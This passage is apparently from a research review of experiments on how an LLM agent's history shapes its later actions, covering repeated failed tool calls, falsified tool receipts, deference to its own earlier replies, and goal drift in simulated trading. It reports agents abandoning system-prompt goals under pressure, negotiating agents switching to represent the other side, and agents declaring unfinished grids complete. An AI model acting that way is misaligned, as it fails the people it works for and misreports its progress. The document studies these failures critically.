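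*Feedback That Backfires* reports an experiment in which deletion made things worse. To find out why small models become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, the study followed the same call with an error message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the increase, regardless of the message that followed. More detailed error messages and instructions not to repeat failed calls made no detectable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase.

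The study then let a model with 0.5 billion parameters act freely on 24 office tasks. With the usual history, 31% of its failed calls were exact copies of calls that had already failed. When the program deleted each failed call and its error message, the share rose to 80%. Deletion restored the context that had produced the failed call, and the model always produced its most likely output, so it made the same call again. An agent that sampled its outputs would have some chance of making a different call.

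Descriptions of the failed calls lowered the share of repeats to 16%, though with so few tasks the difference from 31% could be due to chance. Blocking exact repeats lowered it to 8%. Neither method helped the model solve more tasks, because it often failed for other reasons, such as announcing an action in prose instead of calling the tool. The results are weak evidence about current large agents, because the largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters and the larger version within each model family repeated itself less.

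### Errors that remain in the world

The errors in these experiments existed only as text, but a real agent's mistake often has consequences, such as an email to the wrong person. Deleting the mistake from the agent's context does not undo those consequences. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the record from the world. The record is everything the agent can read about its past, including the receipts in which tools report whether an action worked. The world is what the agent's actions have changed, such as files and database entries.

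Their first test uses AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and uses tools to find the right item for each slot. The researchers froze 319 runs about two thirds of the way through, after the agent had entered a wrong item. They then restored each grid exactly and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue the run four times, each time with a different version of the record. They measured recovery as the share of the next unfinished slots that held the right item at the end. There were usually three of these slots, usually including the one with the wrong item.

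| Record given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note that names the mistake and the right item | 65.8% |
| Falsified, so that the agent appears to have entered the right item | 43.7% |

The grid held the wrong item in all four cases. The falsified record lowered recovery by 6.4 points (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9), even though it contained the right item, as the truthful note did. If the models were merely copying a correct value they could see, both should have raised recovery.

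The model may have treated the slot as finished and left it alone, which would explain the 2.3 points of the loss that come from that slot. The other 4.1 points come from slots that the edit did not mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for them.

Most of the note's benefit, 11.6 of 15.2 points, came from the slot whose answer the note supplied. In a further experiment, a note that pointed out the mistake without giving the right item had no detectable effect. The models therefore gained mainly from receiving the answer, which a program that cleans up an agent's history usually doesn't have. Besides being true, the note differs from the falsified record in that it comes from the user, appears at the end and indicates that work remains. A fairer test of the effect of truth would add a truthful correction inside the original call and a false note.

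The second test uses AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with a shared database. The researchers froze runs of 65 tasks just after the agent had successfully changed the database. They then varied the receipt in the agent's record, which reported either success or failure, and the database, which either contained the change or did not. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

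| Database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered completion by 16.9 points when it was false and raised it by 10.4 points when it was true, a difference of 27.3 points. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models, for a total of eight, and seven showed a clear difference in the same direction. The exception was GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

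False reports of failure caused a different kind of damage, such as duplicate database entries. When the original change had added an entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical one in 51% of runs after a receipt that falsely reported failure, compared with 4% after one that correctly reported success. The receipts' wording may have contributed to this difference, because only the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

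The researchers created the mismatches in AppWorld, but agents can also misjudge the state of the world without interference. In the original AgentCE-Bench runs, agents declared 1,074 grids complete, and 393 of those still contained a wrong item whose entry a tool had confirmed.

### When deleting errors helps

One rule would reconcile most of these findings. Removing an error from the record helps when the error was only text, which fits the running sum and the ALFWorld deletions. It hurts when the error's effects remain in the environment, which fits the falsified grid records.

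But the repeated tool calls do not fit this explanation, because those errors were only text and deleting them made repetition far more common. An agent can also use the record of a failure to see what it has already tried, and the small model tried something else only when its context changed. In ALFWorld, the agent could have taken several turns of other actions since a deleted failure, so the deletion did not necessarily recreate the context that had produced it.

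In a further experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues corrected the wrong item in the grid and again compared the original record with the rewritten one. The rewritten record now matched the grid and the original was out of date, so rewriting should have helped if mismatch were the whole problem. It had no measurable benefit for any of three models, and it lowered recovery by 5.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rewriting lowered recovery by 5.5 points while the wrong item was in place and by 1.6 points after it was corrected. The state of the grid therefore matters, but making the record match it was not enough for rewriting to help.

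The studies also differ in how much of the record they changed. Sinha and colleagues varied the error rate of an entire history, up to 100%. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote a single action in a long record, which in one sampled case had 391 messages and about 114,000 tokens. Removing one error from a record that long would do little to reduce self-conditioning, even if the models are prone to it, but one false statement about the grid can mislead them immediately. The harm from falsified records is therefore not evidence against self-conditioning.

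Deleting the details of an error from the agent's history looks safest when the failed action changed nothing and the history still shows that the agent tried it. If the action did change something, fixing that change matters more than editing the history. In either case, developers can check an edit by replaying saved runs with and without it.

### Thinking models and newer agents

Many current agents use thinking models, and whether the Qwen3 result applies to them depends on what protected the Qwen3 models. If it was reinforcement learning, newer thinking models should be protected too, since they are also trained that way. If it was the removal of earlier reasoning, the protection may not extend to recent Claude models, which keep that reasoning in the context by default. The Gemma3 test gives some reason for concern, because those models kept their step-by-step reasoning in the history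 and still conditioned on their errors. But they had not had the same training as the Qwen3 thinking models, so the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

The task also matters. In the running sum, every word stays in the context, so a model could in principle ignore its earlier totals and add everything up again. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier edits, because they determine the current state of the code, and a negotiator can't ignore an offer that the other side has already heard.

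Evidence from newer models is indirect. In the AppWorld test, GPT-5.5 ran with medium reasoning, and when the database change was missing, a false success receipt cut its completion rate from 66.9% to 40.8%. Reasoning did not make it immune to a false record. However, believing a receipt is usually sensible, and it is a different weakness from making more mistakes after seeing one's own. Claude Sonnet 5 ran with extended thinking off, so its results don't show whether reasoning helps.

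*The Cost of Failure* also reports that GPT-5.1 completed 33.3% of ALFWorld chores in runs that contained an error and 80.5% in runs that did not. Nobody edited those histories, so harder chores could explain the gap.

The Qwen3 result is therefore good evidence that thinking can prevent self-conditioning, but weak evidence that it does so in today's agents. A direct test would plant different error rates in the history of a newer thinking model, once with its earlier reasoning kept and once with it removed. If accuracy stayed the same across error rates only when the reasoning was removed, the protection would depend on a setting that developers can change.

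## Experiments on an agent's reliance on its earlier statements

An agent's earlier statement can mislead it later, even if the statement was a sensible guess at the time. Suppose the bicycle seller tells the buyer in round 1 that the frame is probably aluminum, and the owner then adds a message saying that it is steel. If the seller keeps describing an aluminum frame, the old statement may be influencing it merely because the words are still in the context, or the statement may carry extra weight because the seller made it, which is own-history deference. Most experiments remove or replace a model's replies, which tests both possibilities at once. A few change only who appears to have made the statement.

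### A task given in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same task either all at once or in pieces. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the version given in pieces, a simulated user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one fact per message. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has no facts left, so a model that guesses wrong can try again.

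The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces and gave them to models across separate messages. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and summarizing documents. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, every model did worse when the instructions came in pieces, scoring 39% lower on average than with the complete instructions. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 91.7% of the math problems when it received them whole and 70.7% in pieces. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

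The list is a kind of fresh-context control, because it gives the model the same facts without a preceding conversation. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the loss, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference, so the loss did not build up gradually in the way one might expect of drift.

Scores also varied more when the instructions came in pieces. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and found that the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores more than doubled, while the 90th percentile fell by 16% on average. When GPT-4o always chose the most likely token, the gap almost disappeared for complete instructions but was still about 30 points for divided ones. Small differences early in a conversation therefore seem to lead to very different results.

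Laban and colleagues suggest that models answer too soon, fill in missing facts with assumptions, and then build on those answers. On the code and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Successive answers also grew longer. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, as if the model had patched an old draft instead of starting again. These correlations do not show that early guesses cause low scores, because a model may guess early on the problems it understands least and would do badly on those anyway.

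Better evidence comes from a test in which the user restated all the facts in one last message. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages | Several messages, then all restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Restating the facts recovered about half of the loss. The models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they saw only the list, although the last message they received contained the same information and they had already had other chances to answer. Something in the earlier conversation lowered their scores, but it could have been the user's incomplete messages, the model's replies, or both.

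### Removing the model's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the assistant's replies from 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds. Four models, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message from round 2 onward, once with the full history and once with each of several reduced versions. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

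One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text, and so did keeping only the latest exchange. Replacing every reply with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, and removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it much more. Cutting the replies did limited harm partly because 36.4% of the later messages were requests that a model could answer without any history.

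Sometimes the old replies made the answer worse. In one conversation, the user received code for UMAP, a data analysis method, and then asked for another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 found it in 14.3% of 729 responses from GPT-5.2.

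To check whether long histories caused the pollution, the researchers took 96 of the flagged responses, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text or code of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The classifier found no pollution in any of the 96 cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated text contains almost nothing that could carry over in the ways the classifier looks for, so a count near zero was expected. The researchers also don't report having GPT-5.2 answer again with its original history, which might have removed some of the flags by chance.

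The main experiment is also limited as evidence about whether models defer to their own earlier statements, because other assistants had written the replies in the logs. When the models saw their own replies, removing those replies often made no clear difference to quality. Huang and colleagues also tested the divided math problems from Laban and colleagues, where removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. The replies therefore probably cause some of that loss.

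Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, extended this test to all six tasks and to newer models. Dividing the instructions still lowered scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B lost between 0.193 and 0.224. The researchers then replayed the conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model generate its last reply again.

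Over 2,973 trajectories, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041) is about a seventh of the average loss from dividing the instructions. The average combines a rise of 0.223 on a task that required calls to software functions with a fall of 0.133 on writing code. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose. The effect may differ between tasks because an early draft of a program contains work worth keeping, whereas an early function call is mostly a guess about what the user wants.

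The placeholder also shortens the history, which could raise the score by itself. To control for this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 trajectories, the short placeholder raised the average score by 0.069 and the length-matched one by 0.068. Shorter histories therefore don't explain the gain, although the control matched word counts, not token counts.

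### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues developed a method called Turn Surgery to find out which replies matter, since replacing the whole history doesn't show this. They replace one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged" and leave everything before it unchanged. They then replay the user's recorded messages, have the model write its later replies again, and compare the new final score with the original. They repeat this for every reply except the last.

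They applied it only to conversations that had gone badly. For tasks scored as right or wrong, this meant the model had succeeded with the complete instruction and failed with the divided one. For other tasks, its score had to be at least 0.10 lower with the divided instruction. Before seeing any results, they selected 237 of the 977 qualifying conversations, with at most eight for each combination of model and task. This gave 1,440 usable replays, or about six per conversation.

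In 63.7% of the selected conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. On tasks scored as right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of the conversations. But averaged over conversations, 57.6% of replacements made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% did harm.

Chance alone could produce a figure close to 63.7%, because each of these conversations had gone badly once and then had about six chances to go better. If replacing a reply had no effect but each rerun had a 15% chance of a better score, at least one of six reruns would do better in 62% of conversations (1 − 0.85^6). Reruns do vary in practice, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token each time. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, only 43 had the same direction in all three runs.

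An unedited-replay control on 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations addressed this problem. From each chosen point, the model continued the conversation once with its original reply and once with the placeholder. The placeholder raised the score by 0.085 more than the unedited replay did (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). It did better in 57 of the 219 comparisons, worse in 35 and the same in 127. This is good evidence that single replies can affect the outcome, but the control covered only one fairly small model and conversations that had already failed.

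Replacing all the earlier replies in those 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 over an unedited replay of the final answer. The harm therefore seems to be spread over several replies, perhaps because they repeat the same mistaken assumption, and replacing one leaves the others in place. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its effect, so discarding the oldest replies would not be a reliable remedy.

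### What a statement contains and whose it is

Removing a model's reply removes both its content and any influence it has because the model wrote it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It could also include advice presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy.

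Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was attributed to another model, showing or hiding it made little difference (33.2% against 31.3%). The visible answer therefore reduced changes mainly because it appeared to be the model's own.

Copying alone doesn't explain this result. In another test, the model had to pick which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was re-evaluating the question.

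The model also had no good reason to treat its first answer as evidence. It had given no reasoning with that answer, so seeing it again added no information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how confident an ideal reasoner would be, given the model's initial confidence and the advice. Without advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible. All of these models are now old, and choosing between two latitudes is much simpler than working with the plans and drafts that an agent accumulates.

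In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui calls the relative drop in accuracy from the first case to the second a blind spot. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second would have a blind spot of 65% (1 − 0.28/0.80). The average across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. The test does not isolate authorship, because a model continues a text when it finds the error in its own reply but starts a new reply when it finds the error in the user's message. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the conversational role in which the error appears. When the errors were ones that models had actually made and left uncorrected, moving them to the user's message let the models catch only 4.3% to 10.8%.

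Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested whether telling a model that it wrote an argument changes how it responds to that argument. They first instructed each model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, the same model answered the question, and if it was right, it received the argument and answered again. One version of the prompt did not say where the argument came from. The other said that the model had produced it in an earlier session, when asked the same question.

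Across seven models, the added sentence raised the average share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 48.7% to 55.7%, an increase of 7.1 points before rounding. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 7.0 for GPT-5.1 and 0.9 for Gemma-4-26B. It was only 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but that model already abandoned 97.3% of its answers without the added sentence. Among the three Qwen models, the effect was smaller in larger models. Nikeghbal and colleagues used only one set of exam questions and did not test models with reasoning turned on.

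Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite effect. Models in their study kept an answer because it was their own, while models in this one gave up their own latest answer for an argument they had supposedly made earlier. A general preference for their own statements can't explain this, because both positions were theirs.

The added sentence also didn't mention that the researchers had told the model to argue for a wrong answer. The argument therefore looked like a conclusion the model had reached by itself, which is some reason to be less sure of its current answer. No version attributed the same argument to another model or a named expert, so part of the 7.1 points may come from naming any source at all.

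Models also tend to judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn. However, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that merely telling a model it was responsible for the action does not have this effect.

### Notes for a successor

An agent can also use a note to tell a new session about its past. Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that they were workers on a team that summarized technical documents. In half of the 3,680 sessions, a manager quickly accepted the work with clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. Each agent then completed a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

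Agents whose manager kept rejecting their work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system and agreed more strongly that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small, about 2% to 5% of the scale. Unequal pay and a rude manager made no large difference.

In a follow-up with 320 sessions, agents wrote short notes for future instances of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents read these notes and did the easy version of the work. On average, those that read notes from agents in the harsh condition still showed the shift in attitudes, although their own work had gone smoothly.

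This shows that a short text can carry an effect of past experience into a fresh context, but it is weak evidence of own-history deference. Hall and Nguyen did not give any agents the same notes under another author's name. An agent could also reasonably treat a warning about arbitrary rules as information about its workplace. The notes rarely mentioned politics, so the new agents had few political statements to defer to. Hall and Nguyen suggest that the model adopts the persona of someone who has done grinding work, which may be a better explanation. This resembles the idea that a model infers from its context what kind of author wrote the text it is continuing.

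The harsh condition also produced longer conversations than the easy one, so length could explain part of the original shift. Hall and Nguyen describe the follow-up as preliminary, and some agents wrote text that identified the situation as an experiment.

### Why a model might hold to its own statements

One explanation, also given for self-conditioning, is that models learn consistency from their training text. Polished writing also seldom shows an author making a mistake and correcting it. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example conversations that developers use to train models. In four large collections for ordinary models, the typical conversation had none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a model on only 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced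 it by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but their training had included few examples of doing so.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, propose a related mechanism. Models are good at following examples in a prompt, and they may treat their own earlier replies as examples to imitate. Wan and colleagues found that models pay strong attention to their previous replies and imitate them more when the history is longer, even in the same state of a task. Because this mechanism does not require the model to recognize itself as the author, replies written by someone else should have the same effect if they appear where the model's own replies would. Such replies appeared there in the logs that Huang and colleagues used, and they also appear there when an agent inherits another model's trajectory.

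A different possibility is anchoring, which in people means staying too close to the first answer or number that comes up, whoever suggested it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that built on their own answers over five turns with models that answered the same question independently each time. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second turn when it answered independently, but stayed at about 0.333 when it built on its earlier answers. In the latter condition, GPT-5.2's error reached 0.629 by turn 5, nearly double its starting level. The sample was very small. The published effect sizes imply about 7 items per model, while the degrees of freedom imply about 15.

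That study did not test whether another model's answers would have the same effect. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 12B and found that the effect disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. If anchoring were the whole explanation, that answer should have made Gemma as unlikely to change its response as its own answer did.

Finally, a model may have good reasons to trust its earlier work. A reply may contain a calculation or a design the user has already accepted, which would be wasted if the model started again. This would explain why removing replies made code worse in the experiment by Li and colleagues. But sensible trust should depend on the quality of the work. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) had GPT-4o rate how closely models' final answers followed their previous replies, and found no visible difference between conversations with good and bad histories.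 Sensible trust also cannot explain why Gemma 3 12B became more confident after seeing just its own answer.

Learned consistency is the explanation that best fits the controlled tests, but it is not clear how much it affects agents on real tasks. The tests that isolate authorship or role use short questions and mostly non-reasoning models. The experiments with longer tasks show that an agent's earlier replies affect its later behavior, but most of that effect could come from the content of the replies rather than from the agent having written them.

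### Whether to call it sycophancy

"Sycophancy toward its own history" is a misleading name for this behavior, because ordinary sycophancy favors the user, while deference to its own history can make a model resist the user. Kumaran and colleagues found both kinds of excessive deference in Gemma 3 12B. The model gave too much weight to its own answer when that answer was visible, but when the answer was hidden, the model reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as an ideal reasoner would. Training a model to stand firm against objections could make it more likely to keep its own mistakes, so using one word for both would wrongly suggest that they have the same cause and remedy.

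It can be hard to tell whether a model is relying on its own earlier statements or deferring to the user. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the user's message contained an argument and attributed it to the model. A model that then changed its answer may have been deferring to its own supposed reasoning, or to a user who seemed to want a different answer.

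## Experiments on accumulated text, competing goals and conversation partners

An agent's context also fills with outside text, such as news, emails, documents and the other party's messages. This text is harder to study than the agent's own errors because it may contain good reasons to act differently. If the bicycle seller lowers its price after twenty messages from the buyer, it may have learned something about the market, given in to repetition, or lost track of the owner's instructions. It might also have lowered the price with any buyer. Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by replacing outside text with filler of the same length, or by running the agent without a partner.

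### Pressure to abandon a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. Each trading quarter, the agent receives new prices and a budget, then buys or sells stocks. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Some stocks serve this goal and others serve a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's trades show which goal it is following.

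In one version, the agent faces 30 rounds of pressure to change course. News articles describe more profitable rivals and investors send worried emails, but nobody tells the agent to change its goal. If it changes course, more articles praise the new direction.

The drift score compares each run under pressure with a baseline run without it. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. This removes the effect of mistakes the agent would have made anyway. But negative differences count as zero in the average over 20 pairs of runs, so chance alone can produce a small positive score.

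They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are all old models now. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Scores fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the change under the simpler prompt could therefore have been sensible, since a portfolio manager has some reason to listen to investors unless told otherwise. The score also covers all rounds so far, so an agent that gives way immediately and then never changes again can score high, even though that isn't drift.

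Another version tests whether an agent can return to its main goal. The system prompt instructs it to maximize profit until the firm has $5 billion in assets, then minimize emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. A failure to switch can't be a sensible update to the agent's goal, because the system prompt specifies when to switch.

All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its new investments in all 240 runs, including some with a profit phase of 64 rounds and over 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold. The other models also made this mistake more often than they bought the wrong new stocks.

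### Length or imitation

A longer profit phase puts more text between the system prompt and the decision and gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing profit. To test length alone, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift scores were much lower than after a real profit phase, except Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for failing to sell old stocks. Distance from the system prompt therefore explains little of the drift. Other kinds of text could still do harm, because a model can easily ignore one repeated token. Varied irrelevant text did disrupt the count in Serval's ledger.

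To test the role of imitation, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies. Models that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to score higher here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive".

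The score also assigns maximum drift to an agent that copies the nonsense, because such an agent stops calling its tools and invests nothing. The test therefore suggests that models imitate what appear to be their own earlier replies, as Wan and colleagues also found, but it does not suggest that they pick up a new goal from those replies.

The researchers also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had played. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some wrong investments after GPT-4o mini's profit phase but had made none after its own. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

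### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* made this kind of handover its main experiment and used newer models. It first repeated the 30 rounds of pressure with an explicit prompt to maximize profit. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the goal with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

Each model then took over a recorded run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted toward low-emission stocks, and managed the portfolio for 10 more rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally drifted further. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini did. When the handover came after a temporary goal that had lasted 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 rounds.

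These results show that a model that resists direct pressure may still be influenced by a bad history. But the new model also inherited the earlier agent's portfolio, so it could keep the wrong stocks without having adopted the earlier agent's goal. After the 32-round phase, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. In one ordinary run with no handover, Qwen3-235B identified the right goal and the stocks it should sell, then kept them because it had received "no explicit sell orders". GPT-5 mini recovered fully from the first handover only when the prompt made clear that the budget included existing investments.

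Uncertainty about the instructions can't explain everything, since Qwen3-235B also wrote of "our commitment to sustainability" after taking over a fund whose only goal was profit. Giving the new model the same portfolio without the transcript would be a useful control. More recorded runs would also help, because every handover in the pressure test started from the same recorded run.

In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds and kept its own history in context. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The edited transcript made it look as if the agent had ignored its goal from the start, which might confuse a careful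 reader, but the current instruction was clear. The experiment doesn't show whether models defer to their own history in particular, because no model received the same history from a different model for comparison.

The effect of a handover was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told agents to put insured patients first, however ill the others were. Of the models that took over after 45 rounds of pressure on GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The study suggests that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. The scores also mean something different here, because an agent that moves toward treating the sickest patients first may be refusing a harmful instruction rather than losing track of it.

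### Persuasion, reading and changes of opinion

Many agents have to read long documents or discuss a question before they act. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question before and after such reading or discussion. They measured stated belief by having the model choose between two positions. They also gave it a task in which its choice of tool or action, such as booking a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

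In the tests of deliberate influence, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, or one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the tests of incidental influence, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched the same topics on the web, then answered 51 survey questions. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers attempts that relied on factual information.

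| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
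| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Persuasion changed more answers than reading did, but the two tests used different questions, so the persuader's intent may not explain the difference. Stated beliefs did not reliably predict actions. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed far more of its stated beliefs than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. In persuasion runs of 2 to 10 rounds with these two models, stated beliefs changed early and then leveled off, but actions kept changing.

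Many of these changes could be sensible. A good argument is a reason to change one's mind about a moral dilemma, and some changes on safety questions were probably improvements. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the requests in those questions, which could persuade the other model that they were harmful. In debates, a model also argued for its assigned side for several rounds, so its own arguments may have influenced its later answer.

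The percentages include any answers that would have changed if the model had just answered twice. The reading results suggest that this matters. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated beliefs, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones. Most of the changes must therefore have canceled out, as one would expect if many were due to chance. The net shift was consistently toward the politics of the text, so reading probably had some effect.

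Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific passages caused the shifts. They hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but the shifts did not consistently shrink. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its information on the topic. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a political book can make its author's views clear even with those sentences hidden. The test was also small, with three texts of each political leaning and ten questions. Testing a politically neutral text of the same length would show how much of the shift comes from length alone.

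### Agents that take the other side's role

A conversation can also make an agent lose track of whom it represents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer and seller agents, each with its own instructions and private information, negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and business supplies. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers use the term echoing for cases where an agent abandons its role and behaves like its partner.

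The researchers tested 66 combinations of agents in more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had echoed, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of deal. GPT-4o's rate as a customer was 58% when buying a car and 17% when buying supplies. The researchers examined only conversations that ended in a deal, so a developer who tracked only whether deals were completed would have missed all of these failures.

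Echoing is unlikely to be a sensible response to new information. A customer may learn something that justifies paying more, but nothing the hotel says gives the customer's agent a reason to represent the hotel. Vague instructions don't fully explain echoing either. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across three versions of the prompt, one of which included a statement that the agent was not responsible for the hotel's success. Thinking made little difference. Models with thinking echoed at an average rate of 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for those without.

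Customer agents that echo may be returning to their default behavior rather than copying their partners. They echoed more often than seller agents, and developers train models mainly to assist users, which is closer to a seller's role. A return to this default would be expected if the agents' instructions lose influence. Pairing two customer agents would help to distinguish these explanations, because if one of them still began to talk like a seller, it would have no seller to copy.

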